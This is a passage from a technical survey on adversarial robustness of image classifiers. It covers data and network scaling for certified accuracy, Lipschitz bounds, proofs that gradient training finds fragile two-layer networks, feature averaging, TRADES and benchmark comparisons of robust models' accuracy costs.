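To see whether data limit robustness in practice, Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most were 1-Lipschitz networks, which are designed to have an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so their certified accuracy can be computed directly from their margins. When training on fewer images, they made proportionally more passes through the data to keep computation constant.

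On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. Adding data made little difference for small subsets of CIFAR-100, where accuracy was close to chance, or on MNIST as accuracy approached 100%. Convolutional and fully connected networks performed similarly after long enough training. More computation without more data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

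Prach and Lampert suggest that the distance to the nearest training image may explain why certified accuracy rises steadily with each doubling of the training set. With k = 28, each doubling shortens this distance by about 2.4%. If certified accuracy rises in proportion as the distance shrinks, it should rise by a similar amount each time.

Another experiment tested whether the networks were too limited. A fully connected 1-Lipschitz network trained for 3,000 passes without random crops or other image alterations had nearly 100% certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at radius 1. Its certified accuracy on test images was much lower. In a separate experiment, one architecture reached either 93.2% standard accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 76.8% standard and 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on a parameter of the loss. No value gave good results on both measures.

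These experiments show that the architecture can fit 50,000 images robustly and can generalize well without being robust. Prach and Lampert acknowledge that the experiments do not show that the architecture is large enough to be robust on the whole population of images.

### Small features that predict the label

In the theorem, standard classifiers succeed by using a feature too small for a robust classifier to rely on. Prach and Lampert looked for such features in CIFAR-10 with principal component analysis, which orders directions in the input space by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the 3,072 components and trained a standard network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the resulting images.

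| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on them alone reached 85% accuracy. Adding them to the first 16 components raised standard accuracy from 43% to 86%, but raised certified accuracy by only four points. CIFAR-10 therefore has small features that help standard classifiers much more than robust ones.

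These features do not account for most of the gap between the two networks. With only components 1 to 512, standard accuracy was still 91% and certified accuracy 61%, almost the same gap as with all components. Smaller features within those components could still contribute to the gap.

Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. Their experiments support this for the networks and training methods they used, but cannot rule out that another method could learn a more robust classifier from the same 50,000 images.

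### More images and larger networks

Prach and Lampert added up to a million images from a diffusion model to CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy kept rising as they added images, but the gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. They suggest that the lower quality of the generated images may be partly responsible.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) varied the size of a 1-Lipschitz network and the data. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

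| Parameters | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images in training, the larger network had higher certified accuracy than the smaller one at the smallest radius but lower accuracy at the other two. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to robust overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at every radius, by 6.0 points at the smallest and 11.6 at the largest. With these images, doubling the network's size also raised certified accuracy at every radius.

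These results support the view that the amount of data limits robustness, especially at larger radii. But the gain at the radius Prach and Lampert used was only 6 points. Adding about a million generated images to CIFAR-10 doubles the data more than four times, so a gain of 5 points per doubling would have exceeded 20 points.

Network size also affects certified accuracy. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, Hu and colleagues increased their network from one to two billion parameters without using generated images, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 21.1% to 22.4%. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports that enlarging an older design from 2.6 million to 41.3 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 6 points. The paper agrees with Prach and Lampert about data, but concludes that robust training needs both datasets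 and networks to be an order of magnitude larger.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under ℓ∞ attack improved with network size and the amount of synthetic data, then levelled off near 90%. Low-quality synthetic images limited the benefit.

### Lipschitz constants and the train-test gap

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust test error. *Does Order Matter* connects the two for squared loss, starting from a simple inequality.

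Let T be the clean training loss, the mean of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the training inputs. The robust training loss replaces each term with its largest value on the ball of radius ε around xᵢ. Write eᵢ for |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then every point x′ in the ball satisfies

|f(x′) − yᵢ| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| + |f(x′) − f(xᵢ)| ≤ eᵢ + Lε.

Squaring and averaging over the training inputs shows that the robust training loss is at most

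mean of eᵢ² + 2Lε · mean of eᵢ + L²ε².

The first term is T. The mean of eᵢ is at most the square root of the mean of eᵢ², which is √T. The robust training loss is therefore at most

T + 2Lε√T + L²ε² = (√T + Lε)².

On new data, the robust loss is at least the clean loss, which is at least the noise level σ². The gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is therefore at least σ² − (√T + Lε)². A function with fit margin γ has clean training loss T = σ² − γ, so the gap is positive whenever Lε < σ − √(σ² − γ).

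In the earlier example, 5% of labels are flipped and σ² is 0.19. A function with L = 1 that fits every label exactly has a robust training loss of at most 0.01 at ε = 0.1, so the gap is at least 0.18. With L = 5, the bound on the training loss is 0.25, which exceeds σ², so the inequality no longer implies a gap.

This gap comes from fitting noisy labels, and the inequality does not imply a gap when σ² is zero. The guaranteed gap is also largest at ε = 0, where it equals γ, and shrinks as ε grows, so the inequality cannot explain why adversarially trained image classifiers have a much larger train-test gap under attack than on unperturbed images.

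The same derivation, with averages over new inputs instead of training inputs, shows that robust test loss is at most (√(clean test loss) + Lε)². With a clean test loss of 0.04, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the robust test loss is at most 0.09. A small global Lipschitz constant therefore ensures robustness on unseen inputs if the function also predicts them well without perturbations, whereas correctness on balls around the training inputs does not ensure it.

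*Does Order Matter* then uses the forced gap to derive a lower bound on L. A class of functions can have a large gap only if it can fit random signs, and Lipschitz functions have a limited ability to do so. For the class of all bounded L-Lipschitz functions, the bound recovers the n^(1/d) rate of Wu and colleagues.

A second version considers only functions whose robust loss on the population is small, and its bound depends on ε. If ε, γ and σ are fixed, this bound levels off at order 1/ε as n grows. It is weaker than the n^(1/d) bound when n is very large because the gap it starts from shrinks as Lε grows. The n^(1/d) bound still applies to these functions, so the leveling off does not mean they can have a smaller L.

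## Why training can miss a robust network that exists

Yang and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network fails under attack on every image it was trained on. Adversarial training makes the same architecture robust on more than 90% of those images, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failure. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, for some datasets, ordinary training leads to a fragile two-layer network even though a robust one fits the same data.

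### Gradient flow and the margin in parameter space

Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, is easier to analyse. The theorem covers the exponential loss, e^(−y·f(x)), and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where the label y is +1 or −1. Both losses approach zero as y·f(x) grows but never reach it. Once the network classifies every training input correctly, larger parameters keep lowering the loss, so the parameters grow without limit.

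Let θ be the list of all parameters of a two-layer ReLU network without an output offset. Multiplying θ by α multiplies every score by α² and changes no label, so only the direction of θ matters. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that once gradient flow has classified all the training inputs correctly, this direction converges to a stationary point of the following problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input.

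This is equivalent to finding the largest margin for parameters of a given size. A stationary point satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for a minimum but need not be even a local minimum.

For a linear score w · x, the distance from x to the boundary is |w · x|/‖w‖, so maximizing the margin for a given parameter size also maximizes the distance in input space. With a hidden layer, it need not, because the size of θ depends on every parameter, including the offsets, while the distance to the boundary depends on how many units respond to the same perturbation near x.

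### One hundred orthogonal inputs

Suppose there are 100 training inputs in 100 dimensions, and input i has the value 10 in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. The first 50 inputs are labeled positive and the rest negative. Inputs with different labels are 14.1 apart, so the half-separation is 7.07.

Vardi and colleagues compare two networks on data of this kind. In the robust network, unit i computes ReLU(0.2 · coordinate i − 1) and has output weight yᵢ. Unit i outputs 1 at training input i, and the value inside its ReLU is −1 at every other training input. A perturbation shorter than 5 changes the value inside each ReLU by less than 1, so the input's own unit stays on, the others stay off, and the score keeps its sign.

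The fragile network drops the offset and halves the weight, so unit i computes ReLU(0.1 · coordinate i). The scores at the training inputs stay the same, but each input is now exactly at the threshold of the other 99 units, where a tiny change can switch them on.

Let u be the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones, a vector of length 100. Subtracting u/51 from a positive input lowers its own unit to 50/51 and raises each of the fifty negative units to 1/51, so the score is zero. This perturbation has length 1.96, and a slightly longer one in the same direction flips the label. That longer perturbation flips all fifty positive inputs, and reversing its direction flips all fifty negative ones.

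Merging the units of each class makes the parameters even smaller. One unit then computes 0.1 times the sum of the first fifty coordinates, and the other does the same for the last fifty. The table gives the smallest ‖θ‖² each network can reach by rescaling its two layers against each other, which leaves the function unchanged.

| Network | Hidden units | ‖θ‖² | Effect of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
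| One unit per input, with offsets | 100 | 204 | None shorter than 5 changes the sign |
| One unit per input, no offsets | 100 | 20 | One direction flips every input just beyond 1.96 |
| One unit per class | 2 | 2.8 | One direction flips every input just beyond 1 |

All three networks have a margin of 1 at every training input, and the most fragile one has the smallest parameters. Training may not produce any of the three, but the theorem applies to every stationary point.

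### The theorem and its conditions

The training inputs must lie on a sphere of radius √d, and each class must make up at least a fixed share of them. Let κ be the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. The number of inputs n must be at most (d + 1)/(3(κ + 1)), so the inputs must be few and nearly orthogonal.

A robust network exists under much weaker conditions. If all the inner products are at most c · d in absolute value for some c below 1, some network with one unit per input tolerates every perturbation of length up to (1 − c)√d/4. When d is large and n is at most polynomial in d, random inputs satisfy this condition for c = 1/2 with high probability, which gives a tolerated length of √d/8.

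In contrast, at every stationary point of the margin problem, a multiple of u with length of order √(d/n) is enough to flip the network's classification of each of the n training inputs. This holds for any network width and any starting point from which gradient flow reaches zero loss. When n is proportional to d and the inner products between inputs are bounded, the length does not grow with d. For about √d/log d random inputs, it is of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

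For random inputs with d = 10,000 coordinates, the limit allows n to be only about 12. Then √(d/n) is about 29, ignoring constant factors, compared with √d = 100.

### Why one direction flips every input

The KKT conditions give a formula for the weights of each hidden unit. If unit j has output weight vⱼ, its weight vector is

wⱼ = vⱼ · (sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ over the inputs on which unit j is active),

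where the λᵢ are non-negative and an input exactly on the unit's crease may count in part. For a unit with a positive output weight, wⱼ is therefore a weighted sum of positive inputs minus a weighted sum of negative ones.

The inner product of one term, yᵢxᵢ, with u is at least d − nκ, because the input's product with itself contributes d and each of the other inputs subtracts at most κ. The limit on n makes this bound positive, so subtracting a positive multiple of u from an input never raises the value inside any positive unit and never lowers it inside any negative unit. The effects add up across units, so extra width does not help.

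Some negative units may be off at the input, so slightly increasing the values inside them has no effect on the score. Vardi and colleagues show that these values are not far below zero. The first part of the perturbation raises them to zero, where the units turn on, and the second part lowers the score by at least 2. Under these conditions every training input has a score of exactly +1 or −1, so this drop is enough to flip a positive score. The perturbation is a multiple of u of order 1/n, and u has length about √(nd), so the perturbation has length about √(d/n).

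The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works against every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach from those data. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues observed, that perturbations computed against one network often work against another.

In experiments, the effect also appeared with n far above the limit. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with random labels in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, using up to d^1.5 inputs, or about 31,600 at d = 1,000. Moving inputs along a single direction, by a distance well below √d, still flipped the classification of every input whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, and these inputs made up at least 92% of each training set. When n equaled d, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

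### Feature averaging

Frei and co-workers extended these results from training inputs to new inputs drawn from clustered data. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows which network gradient descent finds on such data.

Their distribution has k clusters with orthogonal centres of length √d and standard Gaussian noise around each centre. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the training labels give the class but not the cluster. Sorting handwritten digits into even and odd is a similar task, with the ten digits as clusters.

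Li and colleagues prove that all units with a positive output weight end up with nearly the same weight vector, a multiple of the sum of the positive centres. Likewise, units with a negative output weight end up with nearly the same multiple of the sum of the negative centres. This is the one-unit-per-class network from the table, with cluster centres in place of single inputs. Its standard accuracy is nearly perfect, but its robust accuracy is nearly zero at ℓ2 radii of order √(d/k). A network with a separate unit for each cluster is robust at radii of order √d.

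With two classes of k/2 clusters each, a perturbation of length √(d/k) moves a cluster centre to the decision boundary of the averaged network. Half the distance between centres of different classes is √(d/2), so averaging shrinks the tolerated radius by a factor of √(k/2), which is about 2.2 for ten clusters and 22 for a thousand.

The proof assumes that the output weights are fixed and that training starts from very small random weights. It also requires the number of coordinates d to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples n to be at least of order k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. With ten clusters and constants of 1, that means 10 billion coordinates and 10 million examples. Averaging does not seem to require numbers this large, because it also appeared in an experiment with ten clusters, 3,072 coordinates and 1,000 examples.

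*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) explains the averaging by the early phase of training. While the weights are tiny, all scores are close to zero, so all training inputs have about the same influence. A ReLU unit has slope 1 wherever it is active, so a cluster centre almost at right angles to the unit's weights pulls on them as strongly as a closely aligned one. A unit with a positive output weight therefore turns towards the average of the positive centres.

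### Training with finer labels

The simplest remedy is to label each training example with its cluster. Li and colleagues train a network with one output per cluster, then add up the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. Under the same assumptions about the data, gradient descent aligns each unit with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-class classifier is robust at radii of order √d, the largest possible up to a constant factor.

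Fitting finer labels does not by itself make a network robust. Li and colleagues construct a network whose weights for each cluster are that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. It identifies the clusters almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero, yet it is as fragile as the averaging network. The remedy works because gradient descent, given cluster labels, reaches a different solution.

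They also tested the idea on images by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five and retraining the last layers of a pretrained ResNet18, a common image network. Each unit's weights correlated about equally with the average features of all five categories in its group when the labels identified only the group, but mainly with one category when the labels identified all ten. In a separate test, they trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on the two CIFAR-10 groups and on even and odd MNIST digits. On the two-class task, networks trained with ten labels were more accurate under ℓ2 attack than networks trained with two.

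Standard training on CIFAR-10 produces fragile networks even though its labels already distinguish ten categories. If averaging is the cause there too, the averaged features must be finer than those categories. Li and colleagues cite studies in which labels for the parts of an object improved robustness, which would fit this explanation.

### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal keep the two-class labels and change the hidden units. Their polynomial ReLU computes

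ReLU(w · x)ˢ / ‖w‖ˢ⁻¹

for some power s. At s = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by the (s − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. At an angle of 60 degrees and s = 3, the unit gives only a quarter of the ReLU output.

This changes how units turn early in training, because the pull of each centre is now proportional to the same power of the cosine. Suppose a unit's weights have cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two orthogonal centres of the same class:

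- At s = 1, both centres pull equally, and the unit turns towards their average.
- At s = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6. Their sum points in the unit's own direction, so the unit does not turn.
- At s = 3, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, and the unit turns towards the nearer centre.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that for s above 2, gradient flow produces a network in which each cluster centre has its own units. They scale the centres to length 1, so centres of different classes are √2 apart, and no classifier can stay highly accurate under perturbations of length √2/2 ≈ 0.71. The trained network comes arbitrarily close to this limit as the clusters become tighter, without training on adversarial examples. A ReLU network tolerates only perturbations of length up to about 1/√k, where k is the number of clusters,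 or about 0.22 with 20 clusters.

In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the polynomial network with s = 3 was nearly optimal. Two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a network with the smooth activation tanh, and a linear classifier were all far from optimal.

The theorem assumes squared loss, equally many training examples from each cluster and small initial weights. It also assumes that each unit starts clearly closer to one centre than to the others, or clearly away from all of them, and that every centre has at least one unit near it. Random initial weights in high dimensions violate this, because they are almost equally far from all the centres. In Min and Vidal's experiments, training from random weights still found the robust network.

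The earlier study also used real images, MNIST digits classified as even or odd. Higher powers gave greater robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly higher standard accuracy than ReLU. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not directly explain the gain. Min and Vidal measured a greater variety of hidden features and suggest that this is the cause.

### Adversarial training has a bias of its own

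Adversarial training changes the loss instead of the labels or the units. It finds the robust classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' example. Allen-Zhu and Li propose that, in two-layer networks, standard training leaves small dense mixtures of features in the hidden weights and adversarial training removes them. They call this feature purification.

Even when models are trained on perturbed inputs, their robustness depends on which solution training finds. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) study which penalty on the weights suits a given kind of perturbation in linear models trained this way. They find that both the optimisation algorithm and the architecture can steer training away from the suitable solution and significantly change the model's robustness. They also test this in deep networks.

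### A fragile and a robust network with the same test accuracy

Standard accuracy alone cannot reveal any of these failures. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) constructs data on which a fragile network and a robust network with the same architecture both make no errors on training or test inputs.

Take inputs with d = 100 coordinates. Half of the data, with label 1, lie at the corners of a cube centered at the origin, where every coordinate is 0.1 or −0.1, so they are at distance 1 from the origin. The other half, with label 0, are also at distance 1 but have at least one coordinate beyond ±0.2, so the two classes are at least 0.1 apart.

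Both networks use two hidden units per coordinate to check whether an input lies inside a cube, and output 1 if it does. The fragile network uses a cube with walls at ±0.1, so every input with label 1 lies on its boundary. The robust network uses walls at ±0.15 and gives the right label for every perturbation shorter than 0.05.

In the fragile network, a small random perturbation leaves the label of a corner unchanged only if all 100 coordinates move inwards, which has probability 2^(−100). Almost any single perturbation therefore flips the labels of almost all the inputs with label 1, which make up about half of the dataset.

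A larger test set would not help, because the networks agree on every input the distribution can produce. Penalties on large weights do not help either, because the two networks have identical weights. Their offsets differ by 0.05. Multiplying the first-layer weights and offsets of both networks by the same positive constant changes no label, but it multiplies this difference by the constant. A constant of 0.001 makes the difference 0.00005, and a constant of 1,000 makes it 50. Bastounis and colleagues use this scaling to obtain pairs whose parameters are arbitrarily close or arbitrarily far apart. Whatever the constant, the offsets of the robust network are 50% larger than those of the fragile one.

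The robust network depends on this particular distribution. If the inputs with label 1 sit at the corners of the cube with walls at ±0.15 instead, the network still labels them correctly, but they now lie on its boundary and it fails in the same way. Bastounis and colleagues also move only some of the corners outwards. A finite sample may then contain none of the moved corners, so the network passes every robustness check on the sample and still fails on a later input. Such failures must be rare if a large sample is likely to miss them. If 1 in 100,000 inputs caused a failure, a sample of 50,000 would contain no such inputs 61% of the time.

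The construction does not show that training would select the fragile network. The theorem uses a loss that depends only on the final 0-or-1 output. Logistic loss depends on the score before the threshold, which is exactly zero at every corner in both networks. Slightly raising the fragile network's output offset would lower the logistic loss at the corners and move the decision boundary away from them. Random noise would also quickly cause errors in this network, whereas it barely affected the MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues.

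### When perturbed data are harder to fit

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, give an explanation that does not depend on gradient descent. They consider two-layer networks with parameters between −1 and 1 that minimise the logistic loss on the training set. They argue that if simple features are enough to fit the unperturbed inputs, minimising the loss favours these features over robust ones that are harder to fit.

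The theorem has two conditions. First, some network of a given width fits all the training inputs with a margin of at least c₀. Second, there is a way to choose one perturbed copy of each input so that no network of that width has an average margin above c₁ on the originals and copies together. A low c₁ means the perturbed data are hard to fit.

In the proof, minimising the loss gives the original inputs an average margin of roughly c₀ or more. The average over originals and copies is at most c₁, so the average over the copies is at most 2c₁ − c₀. With c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0.3, this bound is −0.4, so the network must get some of the copies wrong.

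The number of copies the network gets wrong depends on how large its scores can be. A network of width m can produce scores of order dm, so a few very wrong answers could make the average negative. With d = 3,072 and m = 100, an average of −0.4 guarantees an error on only about one copy in a million. The theorem strongly limits robust accuracy only if c₀ − 2c₁ is comparable to dm. The theorem also does not refer to features, so the claim that training favours simple ones is an interpretation of the two margins.

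### From two layers to deep image classifiers

Gradient flow also converges to stationary points of the margin problem in deeper ReLU networks whose scores scale with a power of the parameters. The fragility proof does not extend to these networks, because it relies on the formula for the weights of a two-layer network. The evidence for deeper networks is experimental and comes from the four-layer network of Min and Vidal and the ResNet18 tests of Li and colleagues.

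Convergence is also very slow. Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10^(−30), far lower than in ordinary training. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that averaging appears after a finite number of steps, but their proof requires small initial weights and exactly orthogonal clusters. Images satisfy the orthogonality condition only roughly, at best. After Min and Vidal subtracted the average MNIST image, images of the same digit usually had a large positive correlation, and images of different digits had a small or negative correlation.

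The theorems predict that some adversarial perturbations work on many inputs and that some transfer between networks, as happens in practice. They also give a concrete reason why standard training can produce a fragile network when a robust one exists. Something similar could plausibly happen in deep image classifiers, but nobody has shown how much of their fragility comes from it.

Adversarial training made Yang and colleagues' network robust on most of its training images, so the bias of standard training cannot explain why the network does much worse on new images.

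## What trained image classifiers achieve

Adversarial training has improved since Yang and colleagues' experiments. Their most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 52% of test images correctly under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255. The best networks now classify 75% correctly under stronger attacks at that radius. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound can be proved robust rather than only tested, but mostly against much smaller perturbations.

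### An attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training looks for network parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)].

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss on a training image. The outer minimisation then adjusts the network to lower its loss on the perturbed images.

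For a linear score, the inner problem has an exact solution: the worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts every pixel by ε against the label.

Deep networks have no such formula, so training usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the ball. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255, so a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

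PGD can miss the worst perturbation. Brau and colleagues point out that training then minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it gives no guarantee for the other perturbations in the ball.

### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and co-workers introduced in 2019, is based on the division of robust error into two parts:

robust error = standard error + boundary error,

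where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that a perturbation of size ε can flip. The table splits the measured error of three CIFAR-10 networks in this way. The first two are from Yang and colleagues' experiments.

| Network | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6.2% | 93.8% | 100% |
| TRADES | 15.5% | 35.9% | 51.4% |
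| Bartoldson and colleagues, TRADES with generated images | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

The true boundary errors may be higher, because attacks can miss adversarial examples.

The TRADES loss has one term for each part of the robust error:

loss(f(x), y) + β · maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where D measures how much the predicted probabilities for the original and perturbed images differ. The first term lowers the standard error, and the second lowers the boundary error by keeping the output steady within the ball. The second term ignores the label, so it also steadies the output around misclassified images. A larger β puts more weight on stability.

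Networks trained with different versions of adversarial training tend to fail on the same images. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of four methods, including TRADES, and attacked each network with ten-step PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, the four networks either all classified the attacked image correctly or all misclassified it. Up to 40% of the attacked images were misclassified by all four.

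Wang and colleagues conclude that requiring the original label on every perturbed image is too strict. But all four methods would also fail on the same images if there were too little training data. Bartoldson and colleagues' network fails on only 26.3% of the test set, so if the perturbation radius was the usual 8/255, it must withstand attack on some of the images on which all four methods failed.

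Wang and colleagues propose adding a second version of each class for hard perturbed images and converting it back to the original class at the end. They keep this conversion outside the part of the network that gradient attacks can access, so the robustness gains they report may partly reflect attacks that did not target the final prediction.

### The cost in standard accuracy

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests every model with AutoAttack. A common test matters because developers often overestimate the robustness of their own methods. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, report that AutoAttack's creators tested 49 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight.

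Papers on robust networks usually compare them with earlier robust networks, which hides the loss in standard accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated this loss for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The last three columns show how many percentage points the models' mean standard accuracy is below that of undefended models.

| Setting | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Below the best | Below the median | Below matched architectures |
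|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The right baseline for a robust model's accuracy depends on the question. Comparing the model with the most accurate undefended one shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing robustness. But the two models may also differ in architecture and training data, so the gap does not measure the accuracy lost to robustness alone.

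The median baseline depends on which models a leaderboard lists. The undefended ImageNet models range from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy, and using their median accuracy instead of their highest nearly halves the gap.

Matching the architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate because Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same architecture with ordinary training. For example, Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. The larger network would probably do better with ordinary training, so this comparison probably understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

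Bunzel's approximate matches for CIFAR-100 appear to contain an error. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a standard accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its match. The match would then have an accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the CIFAR-10 accuracy of WideResNet-40-8. The similar WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high.

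Among exact matches, the average gap is 7.9 points under ℓ∞ attack and 4.0 under ℓ2 attack for CIFAR-10, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 (from only ten models), and 8.5 for ImageNet. Even exact matches do not control for training data. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ setting used additional data, while many of the baselines come from the papers that introduced the architectures.

### The most robust networks

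The averages include models from as early as 2018, and the most robust model in each setting does much better.

| Setting | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 12.2 |

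All four networks use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and co-workers that makes a trained network's internal features sparser. The first has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which reached 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap in standard accuracy to the best undefended model on CIFAR-10 among models defended against ℓ∞ attacks. Its standard accuracy is 95.23%, which is 4.27 points lower than the undefended model's.

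In the ℓ2 setting, the most robust model is 0.17 points more accurate than the model with the closest architecture. That model is again the smaller WideResNet-40-8, so the comparison does not show that robustness was achieved without losing accuracy.

The newest models in VanillaBench date from 2024, and more recent papers give little sign of a stronger CIFAR-10 network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on RobustBench, and Brau and colleagues describe that network's 74% as the state of the art. Both leave out the slightly higher MeanSparse result.

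Much of the newer work tests methods on smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, reports 86.65% standard accuracy and about 50.6% under AutoAttack. Someone may have trained a stronger network without submitting it to RobustBench.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether larger networks and more images could close the remaining gap. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They then fitted the test loss with the formula

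loss = A/pᵃ + B/nᵇ + E,

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. The constant E is the loss that remains even when p and n are unlimited. In their main version of the formula, B and E depend on the quality of the generated images.

Training computation is roughly proportional to p · n, so the best choice of p and n for a fixed budget minimises the first two terms while keeping p · n constant. With high-quality images, the fitted formula implies that p and n should grow at about the same rate.

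The previous record holder was too large for its dataset by this standard. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation but on more images, reached 71.6%.

The best network used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors.

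This forecast for one family of networks extrapolates a billionfold beyond the largest training run and assumes the architecture and training method stay the same. A better method could change both the compute required and the plateau.

### Attacked images that people misread

The plateau could also come from attacks that change what people see, as with the altered MNIST digits. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases among the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack.

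Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. The three people then labelled the originals. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most people made the same mistake as the network. The others showed no clear object.

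The people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. If they were also right on every image it got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

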